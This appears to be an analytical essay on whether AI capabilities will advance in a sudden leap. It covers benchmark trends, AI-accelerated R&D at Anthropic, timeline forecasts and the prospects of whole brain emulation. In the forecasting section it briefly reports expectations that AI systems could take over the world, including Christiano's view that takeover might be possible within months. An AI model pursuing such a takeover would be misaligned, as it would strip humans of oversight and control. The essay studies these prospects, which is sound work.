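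This is probably the best evidence for a leap in recent AI, and it fits Grace's observation that leaps often come with a lasting change of pace. It is not conclusive, because several smoothly rising curves predicted the data almost as well, so the change may have been gradual. The speed-up also did not come from a single insight, because within a few months developers had also begun to use more computing power for each answer and more training by trial and error. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier scores to compare with. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that did speed up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training works best.

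Even a startling advance would not be a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, because the trend is so steep. At METR's original rate, ten years of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 145,000. If the best existing model could do tasks that take an hour, a model ten years ahead of the trend would have to do tasks that take one person about seventy years of full-time work. Combined measures also tend to hide leaps, because averaging 37 tests dilutes a jump in any one skill. They can show that overall progress has been fairly smooth even if particular abilities arrived abruptly.

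### Where the gains come from

Three inputs have driven AI's progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, spending on computing power by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The last figure means that reaching the same performance takes about a third of the computation it took a year earlier. Multiplied together, these increases give AI developers roughly ten times as much effective computing power each year.

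A missing insight would show up in the algorithmic part. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of that part to many small changes that add up, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. This is close to what Hanson predicted. But progress can be smooth overall even if some contributions are large, and reasoning models may be one of the large ones.

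Recent estimates put algorithmic progress higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) compared models across many tests and estimated progress at about sixfold a year. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have typically guessed too high. If so, estimates that rely on those guesses overstate the contribution of computing power and understate that of algorithms. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

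### AI systems that work on AI

AI improving AI was a thought experiment in 2008, but researchers can now measure it. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports company figures showing that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken some part in more than 90% of it. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good as the old.

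More importantly, the models themselves appear to be improving faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

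In AI Impacts' terms, 1.9 years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of 0.9 years, spread over several models. So self-improvement has produced faster progress but not, so far, a leap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. But Anthropic's unreleased models fill in the later part of the curve and show a sustained acceleration.

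The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it might give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

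Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, doubts that AI improving AI will lead to runaway progress. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and published in August, he argued that writing code may not be what limits AI research. Researchers also have to choose experiments, see which problems matter and invent new kinds of system, and he had not seen AI do these things. Even if AI could do them all, progress might level off as the problems got harder. METR, which published its findings four months after that recording, saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Its staff interviews partly support Ord's view, as AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and only occasionally by working alone.

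### Forecasts for human-level AI

METR's findings greatly changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers.

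| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI worth more to an AI company than all its human programmers | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| August 2026 | Ord | AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | Median 2038 |
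| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would be more than human-level, so the 35–65% range implies at least as high a chance of human-level AI by then. However, the forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The group's first scenario, in April 2025, had AI taking over its own development in 2027. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that at the end of 2025 Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower and moved the date to around 2030. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had shortened the forecasts again.

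Extending a trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows where the trend has to end. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they don't know this for METR's time horizons, which their group originally used to predict when AI would automate programming. They wrote that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. Ord makes the same objection about human-level AI, arguing that models keep mastering tests that once looked decisive, and that there may be one more layer of ability to master or ten. Ord's 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

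The November forecasts rely on different trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do, and most of these trends point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasts are not independent, because several use the same year of data from one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts moved in the right direction but worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility.

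Christiano is among those who now expect very rapid progress. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause. Such rapid progress is compatible with his older view that a slightly worse system precedes every powerful one, because the worse system may come only a few weeks earlier.

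## Why copying a brain could produce a sudden jump

Engineers who design AI have to find a design that works, while people who copy a brain can use the one evolution has already produced. If they can record a brain's structure accurately enough and run the record on a computer, the copy should think, even if no one can explain how.

The case for a sudden jump also depends on the claim that a brain copy with important parts missing or wrong would have very little value. If so, scanners, models and computers could improve for decades without producing anything that could do paid work. Once researchers overcame the last obstacle, they would have a complete human mind running before anyone could explain how it worked.

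Grace compared brain emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced nanotechnology. The thieves steal a technology instead of inventing it, so their gain depends on what the store contains and hardly at all on how much their lockpicking improved that year. Similarly, a slightly better microscope might make the difference between no emulation and a human one.

Christiano thought the comparison partly apt but too simple, because people could copy a brain with any degree of understanding, from none to full. Grace then suggested a version with many locked boxes, in which people get the whole picture once their lockpicking skill and knowledge of nanotechnology are enough combined. Some boxes open early, so people learn things along the way. Grace still expected a jump as long as a large part of the progress came from copying.

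Grace also noticed that there are no past cases to check the argument against. Any animal ability that people tried to copy closely should follow the same pattern, but Grace couldn't think of another one that anybody tries to copy this way. Aircraft designers, for example, did not reproduce a bird feather by feather. Brains may be unusual, or people who can examine something closely enough to copy it may usually find an easier way to build it.

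### Running a program that nobody understands

In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson described two ways to move an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the program run, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same things. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. An emulator works even if nobody knows how the program does its job. Hanson would emulate the brain in the same way. The makers would have to know how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not why billions of these cells together can plan a holiday.

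This distinction settles much of the dispute about Windows. The 2011 workshop report took the difficulty of reverse-engineering Windows as a sign that brain-inspired AI would be easier than emulation, but it may be a sign of the opposite. Designers who borrow the brain's principles have to reverse-engineer the brain to find them, whereas people who copy it can skip that work. Still, an AI designer might need only two or three ideas from the brain, just as a programmer who has used Windows for a week can imitate its overlapping windows without seeing any of its code.

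Tomasik's example of an emulator, VirtualBox, is a fairly easy case because it normally runs Windows on the kind of processor Windows was written for and passes most instructions straight to that processor. Brain emulation is more like running old console games on a modern laptop, where the software has to imitate a chip of a different design.

One such chip, the 6502, shows that people can copy a system without understanding how it works as a whole. A team photographed its circuits and built a simulation, transistor by transistor, that could run early video games. The team had to know what a transistor does, but it did not need the designers' plan of the chip. Other researchers then studied the chip with the methods of neuroscience. Communications of the ACM reported that they failed to understand it, although it is one of the simplest microprocessors available, and concluded that people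 are far from duplicating the brain with electronics. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the simulation the researchers studied was itself a successful copy of the chip they failed to explain.

A brain is much harder to copy than a 6502. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, whose behaviour engineers understand, while a brain has many types of neuron whose behaviour is only partly known. A game also comes in a separate file that will run on any 6502, but a brain's memories and skills lie largely in the connections among the cells that do the processing, so an error in the scan damages those memories and skills as well as the processing.

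Critics doubt that anyone knows enough to begin. According to Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*, neuroscientists can't mimic brains because they don't know what a simulation should include and what it can leave out. When Horgan raised a similar doubt, Hanson answered that understanding comes in degrees, and that people have built working replacements for many body parts while only partly understanding muscle, bone, blood and skin. This is a fair reply to the demand for a complete theory of the brain, but it doesn't show that researchers know enough about neurons yet. Hanson agreed that none of the three technologies was good enough, but he expected all three to be ready within roughly a century.

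Once a copy worked, its makers could pause it, duplicate it, change one detail in the duplicate and compare the two, which they can't do with a living brain. Hanson's scenario for how emulations arrive, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, relies on such experiments. The first successful project builds an emulation that people can talk to, with as much detail as it can afford. It then tries many ways of simplifying the simulation, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expected the early savings to come easily and to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude.

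Yudkowsky found this much harder to believe than the copying itself. Someone might copy a whole bird without understanding it, but making the copy thousands of times more efficient seems to require knowing how it works. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, leaving plenty to cut. That depends on scale separation, the roadmap's assumption that the brain's larger processes don't depend on its smallest ones. If the assumption holds, researchers can find the unnecessary details by trial and error; otherwise, there may be little to cut.

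### The slowest technology sets the date

Emulation needs computing power, scanning and translation all at once, so it arrives on the latest of their three dates:

arrival = latest of (computing date, scanning date, translation date)

Suppose computing power becomes sufficient in 2030, scanning in 2040 and translation in 2055. Emulation then arrives in 2055. Better microscopes in 2035 would not bring it forward, but a five-year delay in translation would delay it until 2060.

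Meanwhile, computers would have had 25 years to improve beyond what one emulation needs. That surplus is an overhang, an excess of one input that makes a large jump possible when the last missing input arrives. To estimate its size, we can define the computing date as the year when a given budget first pays for one emulation running at human speed. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of g each year, the same budget pays for gⁿ emulations n years later. Genewein and colleagues estimate recent growth at about 1.5-fold a year. The table also includes a slower rate because chips may not keep improving that fast until 2055.

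| Computing ready | Emulation arrives | Years of spare growth | Emulations for the same budget, at 1.2-fold a year | At 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2055 | 25 | 95 | 25,000 |
| 2040 | 2055 | 15 | 15 | 440 |
| 2055 | 2055 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone with enough hardware to run 25,000 emulations at human speed could instead run 250 at a hundred times human speed. Adding copies is easier than speeding them up, because each copy can run on its own machine. Speeding up a copy also requires faster links between processors, because signals have to cross the simulated brain in less time.

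The real surplus could be much smaller, because the three dates affect one another. As the roadmap's levels of detail show, a finer model requires less understanding and more computing power. A team stuck on translation might get past it by simulating more of the cell's chemistry. If the model that worked needed 1,000 times as much computing power as people had assumed in 2030, the surplus would fall from 25,000 emulations to 25.

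Investment could also bring the dates closer together. Once computers and scanners were ready, investors might see that only translation was missing and that the rewards for completing it would be enormous, and pay for more work on it. Grace expected value for money to rise smoothly in most technologies for much the same reason.

Hanson gave a reason to doubt that investors would move so early. He argued that although a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of producing an emulation might be worthwhile for society, nobody able to direct that much money would believe in it, because there are "too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims". He thought dozens of groups would try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. If the cost fell 1.5-fold a year, it would take 17 years to fall from a trillion dollars to a billion, and the overhang in computing power could keep growing all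 that time.

### How much warning people would get

The first working emulation may be too expensive to use. Hanson pointed out that an emulation has little direct value if it costs more than any human worker, allowing for differences in speed. Exclusive rights to one that cost less than most workers would be worth many trillions of dollars. The time between a working emulation and a cheap one would provide warning, and its length depends on which of the technologies needed for emulation comes last.

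If computing power comes last, the interval could be long. James Miller, who contributed to the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky, imagined a group with $300 million to make the first emulation. The group rents about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand off-peak hours. Its emulation takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Miller expected this demonstration to change the world years before emulations dominated the economy, because everyone would expect the price to fall. Governments might spend trillions of dollars trying to be the first to get cheap emulations.

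By Miller's figures, an hour of computing costs $300,000, and an hour's worth of human thought takes ten hours of computing, so it costs $3 million. To compete with a person who earns $100 an hour, that cost has to fall by a factor of 30,000. If computing costs fall 1.5-fold a year, cheaper hardware alone would take about 25 years to achieve this. If Hanson's simplifications cut the cost by a factor of 1,000, hardware would have to cut it only by a further factor of 30, which would take a little over eight years.

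Emulations of animal brains would give even earlier warning. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. If scanning and translation already worked, and the cost of running an emulation were proportional to its number of neurons, someone could afford to emulate a mouse brain about 17 years before a human one. The gap would shrink to five to six years if spending also grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for spending on AI hardware.

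If computing power is the last requirement to be met, people would have time to prepare, but the labour supply could still grow abruptly. Carl Shulman, another contributor, argued that once an emulation costs less than a skilled worker, its owners need not wait for factories to make new computers, because they can switch existing data centres from other work to running copies. For example, a government with access to computers renting for $500 billion a year could run 2.5 million emulations that cost $200,000 a year each.

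If scanning is the last technology to be ready, the chance of a sudden jump depends largely on what is wrong with the scanners. If they are merely slow, they can finish small brains first, so a series of animal emulations would again give warning. A human scan would also be hard to hide, because it would require much faster microscopes or an enormous number of them. On the Wellcome Trust report's figures, imaging a mouse brain takes about 100 microscope-years. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take more than 100,000.

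If the scanners are too coarse, or miss some essential chemistry, they may fail on a mouse for the same reason they fail on a person. An improvement in the method could then make both scans work at about the same time. Computers would be ready, so many copies of the first successful human scan could run from the start. All the copies would come from the few people scanned, which would limit the range of skills available.

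A jump would probably come with the least warning if translation were the last step to be solved. Human scans might already be in storage, with plenty of computing power to run them. The missing piece might be knowledge, such as the rule by which a common type of synapse changes with use. A single laboratory could discover it, try it on a small animal and then apply it to larger brains without further delay. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expected rapid steps from worm to human if the interpretation of scans came last. After a long overhang, the first human emulation might also be cheap enough to do paid work, which would eliminate the years between Miller's expensive prototype and a useful product.

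That scenario assumes that only one or a few rules are missing. But Hanson's own list of requirements includes a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. If researchers have to work these out one by one, they may publish partial results for years, and outsiders could count the cell types that remained.

Computing power seems the least likely of the three to arrive last. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, matching the 2014 supercomputers in Bostrom's estimate would cost less than a hundredth as much in 2026 as it did in 2014. An overhang of computing power may already be building up, unless a working copy of a brain needs much finer detail than most participants in the 2007 workshop expected.

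### What a year's lead would be worth

Hanson did not think any project could get much more than a year ahead of the others. There are probably few basic approaches to emulation, so rivals could imitate the winner without starting again, and news of a success would bring them enormous investment. Selling emulations would also take time, because regulators would have to approve them and employers would have to reorganise their work.

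Shulman replied that a year might be enough if the leader put its emulations to work on improving emulation. The project might have reached this point with a few thousand engineers. It could now run millions of copies of the best ones, and Shulman described the effect with a simple equation:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Here s is the research done so far on emulation design, in researcher-years, and h is the amount of hardware. The efficiency e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as research accumulates.

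The outcome depends on how quickly efficiency rises as research accumulates. If efficiency doubles whenever the stock of research doubles, research grows exponentially, and its doubling time is inversely proportional to the amount of hardware. A stock that doubles every year with the existing hardware would double about every five weeks with ten times as much. But if efficiency rises only with the square root of past research, each doubling of the stock takes about 41% longer than the one before. More hardware speeds up every stage in both cases, which is why an overhang matters so much to Shulman's argument. The equation leaves out experiments and other work that can't go faster, so it probably exaggerates the effect of very large amounts of hardware.

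Hanson thought the easiest savings would soon run out. He also denied that the leader's researchers would be nearly free, because the project could have rented out every emulation it kept for research. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Yudkowsky countered that the leader would still get its researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else paid retail. Shulman also argued for the leader's advantage, saying that rivals could not buy the same amount of research at a similar price until they learned how to make cheap emulations.

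This disagreement is mainly about whether one project could dominate. Even if Hanson is right and several projects finish within a year of each other, everyone else could face a sudden jump. With an overhang, 250 emulations running at a hundred times human speed would do 25,000 person-years of work in that year.

### What an incomplete copy is worth

The case for a jump is strongest if the copy has the right wiring but its neurons respond wrongly. A person can often still talk and work after a stroke destroys part of the brain, because the rest works more or less normally. But an error in the model of a common synapse would affect trillions of synapses at once. General anaesthetics make a person unconscious by changing how brain cells respond, while leaving the wiring in place. Similarly, an emulation with the right wiring but slightly wrong chemistry might be useless.

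An emulation with milder faults might still be useful. Tomasik suggested in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that if a crude emulation left out some cellular or molecular details, ordinary AI techniques could help fill the gaps. For instance, an emulation that couldn't form lasting memories might keep its records in a database. It could do short tasks, and its owner could restart it in the same fresh state every morning. If most early emulations had faults like this, their value would rise in steps. However, they would have to compete with engineered AI, which already does much skilled work, so an emulation that might have found customers in 2008 could be unsaleable now.

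Copies of single brain regions could be valuable as medical implants. A cochlear implant gives the brain much less information than a healthy ear, but it still helps many deaf people, and a partial copy of a damaged brain region might help in the same way. A successful implant would not show that the copied region could do a job by itself, because the patient's own brain would do everything else. Implants might affect the timing of emulation mainly through funding. Hospitals would pay for better models of neurons long before anyone could copy a whole brain, which would bring the translation date forward and shrink the overhang.

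An emulated mouse could not do office work, and real mice are cheap, so its main uses would be in research and as proof that the method works. That proof could be important, because it would answer the doubts that Hanson expected to keep investors away. If it set off a race to emulate humans, human emulations might arrive sooner, but people would know to expect them.

One participant in the 2014 discussion with Grace thought the important jump might come when researchers copied an animal brain. On this view, a human brain is mostly an animal brain with a larger neocortex, the layered outer part that supports much of human thought, so researchers could copy a small brain and enlarge it. But they would have to know how to wire the extra tissue and connect it to the rest, and copying was supposed to make such understanding unnecessary.

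Partial copies may also teach researchers something about how brains work, and AI developers might pay more for that knowledge than anyone would pay for the copies. Tomasik doubted that emulation work would produce much of this knowledge, because he saw it as mostly "copying without insight".

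## Why partial knowledge of the brain may produce AI first

Several researchers doubt that people can copy a brain without learning how it works. They argue that copying a brain requires first learning which of its features matter, and that this knowledge will come piece by piece over many years. Developers can use each piece in an AI without copying a whole brain, so brain-inspired AI should reach human level before emulation does. The argument depends on spillover, the use of emulation research to build AI that is not an emulation.

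### Useful pieces of an unfinished copy

In a passage that *Whole Brain Emulation 2* (2014) reproduces, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that partial results from emulation research would be useful for pattern recognition, AI and brain–computer interfaces. They counted this spillover as a benefit, but it would also help AI, emulation's main competitor.

Gaps in knowledge of the brain hinder emulation more than they hinder AI. Suppose neuroscientists work out how the cortex stores a sequence of events, but not how the brain decides which events to keep. An emulation project cannot proceed until they find out. An AI designer can use the storage mechanism and write a different rule for choosing events. As Eth pointed out, that rule only has to do the same general job as the brain's method.

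Steven Byrnes made a stronger version of this point in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). He argued that a brain circuit's useful function should be fairly simple to describe, even if the way the circuit works is hopelessly complicated. His example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram for years and still can't fully explain how it produces its rhythms, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

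Artificial circuits can have the same property. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip, producing a working circuit of only 37 logic gates. It used stray electrical effects that a human designer would have excluded, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. The 6502 was easier to copy because its designers had kept such effects out, whereas brains evolved under no pressure to exclude them.

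Byrnes is less confident about the brain's older parts, which control instincts. An instinct might help in 500 common situations and do harm in 499 others, in which case nobody could sum up its function neatly. This difficulty matters less for AI, since most of what employers want from a machine depends on learning and planning.

Spillover also seems likely for financial reasons. A participant in an online discussion of emulation asked what people would do with their very expensive data during the decades between scanning an insect and running the first human copy. AI companies are obvious customers, and their payments could fund the next round of scanning.

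### Whether a bigger jump is less likely to come first

In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Christiano guessed that emulation was unusually likely to cause a big jump in capabilities. He also thought emulation was somewhat unlikely for similar reasons, because growing knowledge of the brain would speed up AI instead. Researchers might reproduce particular features of human thought, or find principles to use in other systems, before an emulation became cheap enough to replace people. Grace asked whether he meant that emulation was unlikely because such jumps are rare.

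This suggests a rule: the bigger the jump an emulation would cause, the less likely emulation is to come first. A little arithmetic helps to test it. Let H be human level, A the level that AI would have reached by the time of the first emulation without help from emulation research, and S the extra ability it gained from spillover. Then

jump = H − (A + S)

Suppose human level is 100 and the best AI would be at 60 without spillover from brain research. If spillover adds 10, the emulation is 30 points ahead of the best AI, and if it adds 35, the emulation is only 5 points ahead. If it adds 40 or more, AI reaches human level first or at the same time, and there is no jump. The rule is therefore wrong as it stands. Low spillover makes the jump bigger and also makes it easier for emulation to come first.

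The rule makes more sense as a prior expectation. Someone who thinks big jumps are rare has some reason to doubt that emulation will arrive while AI is still far behind. Grace's historical rate for large, robust jumps is about 0.1% a year for a given trend, or roughly 5% over fifty years. But that rate is an average over things like ships and bridges, which nobody copied whole from nature, so it is weak evidence about a technology that people might copy that way.

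Christiano also described the opposite case, in which neuroscience stays very poor while scanners and computers become good enough to run an emulation. He thought a huge jump could follow. The outcome therefore depends on whether an emulation can work while people still understand so little about the brain.

### Why a scan might not run

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes compared two imaginary programs for emulating a brain. One is a gigantic list of neurons, with the properties and connections of each. The other looks like an unusually complicated machine-learning program. Its learning methods are readable, and a brain scan supplies only what a particular person has learned, as enormous tables of numbers. Byrnes expects only the second kind to work, and programmers would have to know how the brain learns to write it.

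Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which Byrnes quotes, defends the first kind. Hanson argues that because evolution shaped brains to process signals reliably, the physical quantities that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in a cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work on this principle. If Hanson is right, researchers can study each type of cell separately.

Byrnes replied with cases in which the isolation fails. In one, certain neurons in a mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes while her young suckle. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Biologists looking for what synchronized the neurons found neither synapses nor electrical junctions between them. Instead, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals, and these chemicals spread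 through the surrounding fluid. The explanation took another twenty years after the experiments that identified the problem, and a computer model finally reproduced the bursts in 2008.

A map of synapses would not have shown how these neurons communicate. But someone who only wanted to reproduce their function could have written the rule "release a pulse every few minutes during suckling" without knowing how they do it.

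In another of the examples, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food. According to Byrnes, it doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found two chemical changes that probably explain the delay. Both begin in neurons of the insular cortex 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A later nausea signal presumably combines with whatever remains of them. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron responds only to the last few seconds of input would get results that made no sense.

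Byrnes admits that an emulated accountant could manage without this reflex, but suspects that ordinary thinking involves similar slow effects. People seem to recall an idea more easily if they used it three hours ago than if they last used it yesterday, and an emulated scientist without that kind of memory might do poor research.

Hanson's method would still be attractive if the brain had only a few kinds of parts arranged into many different circuits. Byrnes doubts this too. For example, some synapses in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. There may be as many odd parts like this as there are circuits to understand. Byrnes estimates that there are at most a few thousand circuits, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. The gene count is a rough guide at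 best, since genes act in combination.

Eight examples can't show how common such complications are, and two of them come from the hypothalamus, where many circuits do specialised jobs. The cortex may be more regular. Byrnes's point about finding mistakes is harder to answer. When a simulation behaves wrongly, its makers have to work out what is missing. If they don't know what a part is for, they can't tell whether its slow chemistry is essential or whether they have measured the wrong thing. In the breastfeeding case, researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce and still needed decades.

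### Koene's black boxes

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, is one of the field's main advocates. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he said the 2008 roadmap wasn't really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with the brain's structure. It didn't explain how to find out what an unfamiliar piece of brain does.

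Engineers call this problem system identification. They treat the piece as a black box, record the signals that enter and leave it, and look for a formula that turns one into the other. Ted Berger's group used the method to develop an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. The formula belongs to a family called Volterra expansions. For one input it has the form

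y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(i) x(t − i) + Σ k₂(i, j) x(t − i) x(t − j) + …

Here x is the incoming signal, y is the output, and i and j count steps back in time. The k₁ terms give the effect of each earlier pulse by itself. The k₂ terms cover pairs, since two pulses close together may have more than twice the effect of one. Experimenters estimate the k values from recordings.

This requires no theory of memory, but researchers must choose how far back to look. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a one-second window contains 100 single terms and 5,050 pairs. An eight-hour window, long enough for the taste experiment, contains 2.88 million single terms and about four trillion pairs. Nobody could estimate that many values from brain recordings. A researcher who knew about the slow chemical changes could keep the short window and add a variable or two to represent them, so a little understanding would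 greatly reduce the measurement needed.

Koene suggested to Muehlhauser that a good model may itself count as understanding, which is how biologists increasingly use the word. In that sense, emulation researchers have to understand the brain before they can copy it. But an AI designer would learn very little from a table of k values for a patch of hippocampus. By Byrnes's account, Koene went further in a 2021 interview and said that people would understand the brain's algorithms before they could emulate the brain. AI developers could use that kind of understanding.

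### How much AI would gain

So far, AI seems to have gained little from recent neuroscience. Today's AI models use different architectures from the brain's, as Schons points out, and the transformer came out of research on machine translation. One critic of emulation research agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but suggests this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough. If so, the case for large spillover depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

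Copying the brain's smallest parts might also teach AI developers less than the argument assumes. One reader of the 2011 workshop report remarked that someone with a model of a neuron is about as far from brain-inspired AI as someone with a transistor is from ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for producing intelligence, and that the brain shows how to put them together. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but an arrangement that suits living neurons may not suit the much simpler artificial ones.

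A further limitation, Byrnes argues, is that a connectome of the cortex would mainly record what an animal has learned and would give only indirect evidence of how the animal learned it. A machine-learning engineer who had a trained model's weights but not its training code would be in a similar position.

AI methods might instead let researchers avoid most of the neuroscience. A reply to *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* proposed starting with mice. Researchers would cover a laboratory with cameras and sensors, build a detailed virtual copy of it, and train an artificial neural network to move a virtual mouse as the real one moves. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a scan of the mouse's brain. If this worked for people, a scan might be enough to produce a working copy without anyone studying receptors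 or proteins.

The plan replaces knowledge of the brain with training, so it would bring emulation research even closer to ordinary AI development. It might also leave out much of the person, since a childhood memory that never affected the recorded behaviour could get into the copy only through the scan. Byrnes discussed a related proposal to train AI on brain recordings. He thought engineers would prefer video, because YouTube has something like 100,000 years of it, while brain recordings are scarce and expensive. This is a reason to doubt that brain recordings would give AI much of an advantage.

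### Research that favours one route

Some kinds of research help emulation much more than they help brain-inspired AI. Eth argued that the most important is developing nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that would record activity inside a living brain at a scale smaller than a cell. Electron microscopes show structure but destroy the tissue. MRI scanners work on living people but can't show single synapses, and existing electrodes record too few cells. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that automated microscopy and laboratory experiments on tissue samples could be enough. Eth was very doubtful, because chemicals carry signals between neurons in many ways and cells may behave differently outside the brain.

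Brain-inspired AI probably wouldn't need the probes if its designers found the general principles by other means. Eth therefore worried that neuroscience might advance faster than the probes and give AI designers the principles before emulation researchers had the details.

| Research | Value for emulation | Value for brain-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping connections | Essential | Small in the cortex, according to Byrnes |
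| Nanoscale probes | Probably essential, according to Eth | Useful, but designers might manage without them |
| Models of single neurons | Essential | Disputed |
| The cortex's learning rules | Necessary for a copy that can learn | Designers could use them directly |
| Faster computers | Essential, in large amounts | Essential, in smaller amounts |

Better probes would also help brain-inspired AI to overtake other engineered AI, which Eth considered the less dangerous of the two. Eth thought probes might still make brain-inspired AI less likely to come first, because they would also help emulation, and a small gain matters more in a close race. Emulation and brain-inspired AI need similar technologies, so they might arrive at about the same time. Suppose either could be ahead by up to five years, with every gap in that range equally likely. A two-year gain for emulation would change the winner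 in 20% of cases. If the gap between brain-inspired and other engineered AI could be up to thirty years either way, again with every gap equally likely, a two-year gain for brain-inspired AI would change the winner in only about 3%.

The weak point is the assumption that emulation and brain-inspired AI would arrive close together. In 2021 Byrnes guessed that emulation was perhaps 100 years away, but wouldn't rule out brain-inspired AI within 20 or 30. If the gap is close to that large, probes would have to bring emulation forward by decades to change which comes first.

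### Whether to fund emulation

Some people hoped that emulation would be safer and so proposed speeding up its development. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop shared that hope. They had chosen to attend a meeting on the future of AI, so the poll shows little more than that the idea was popular in those circles.

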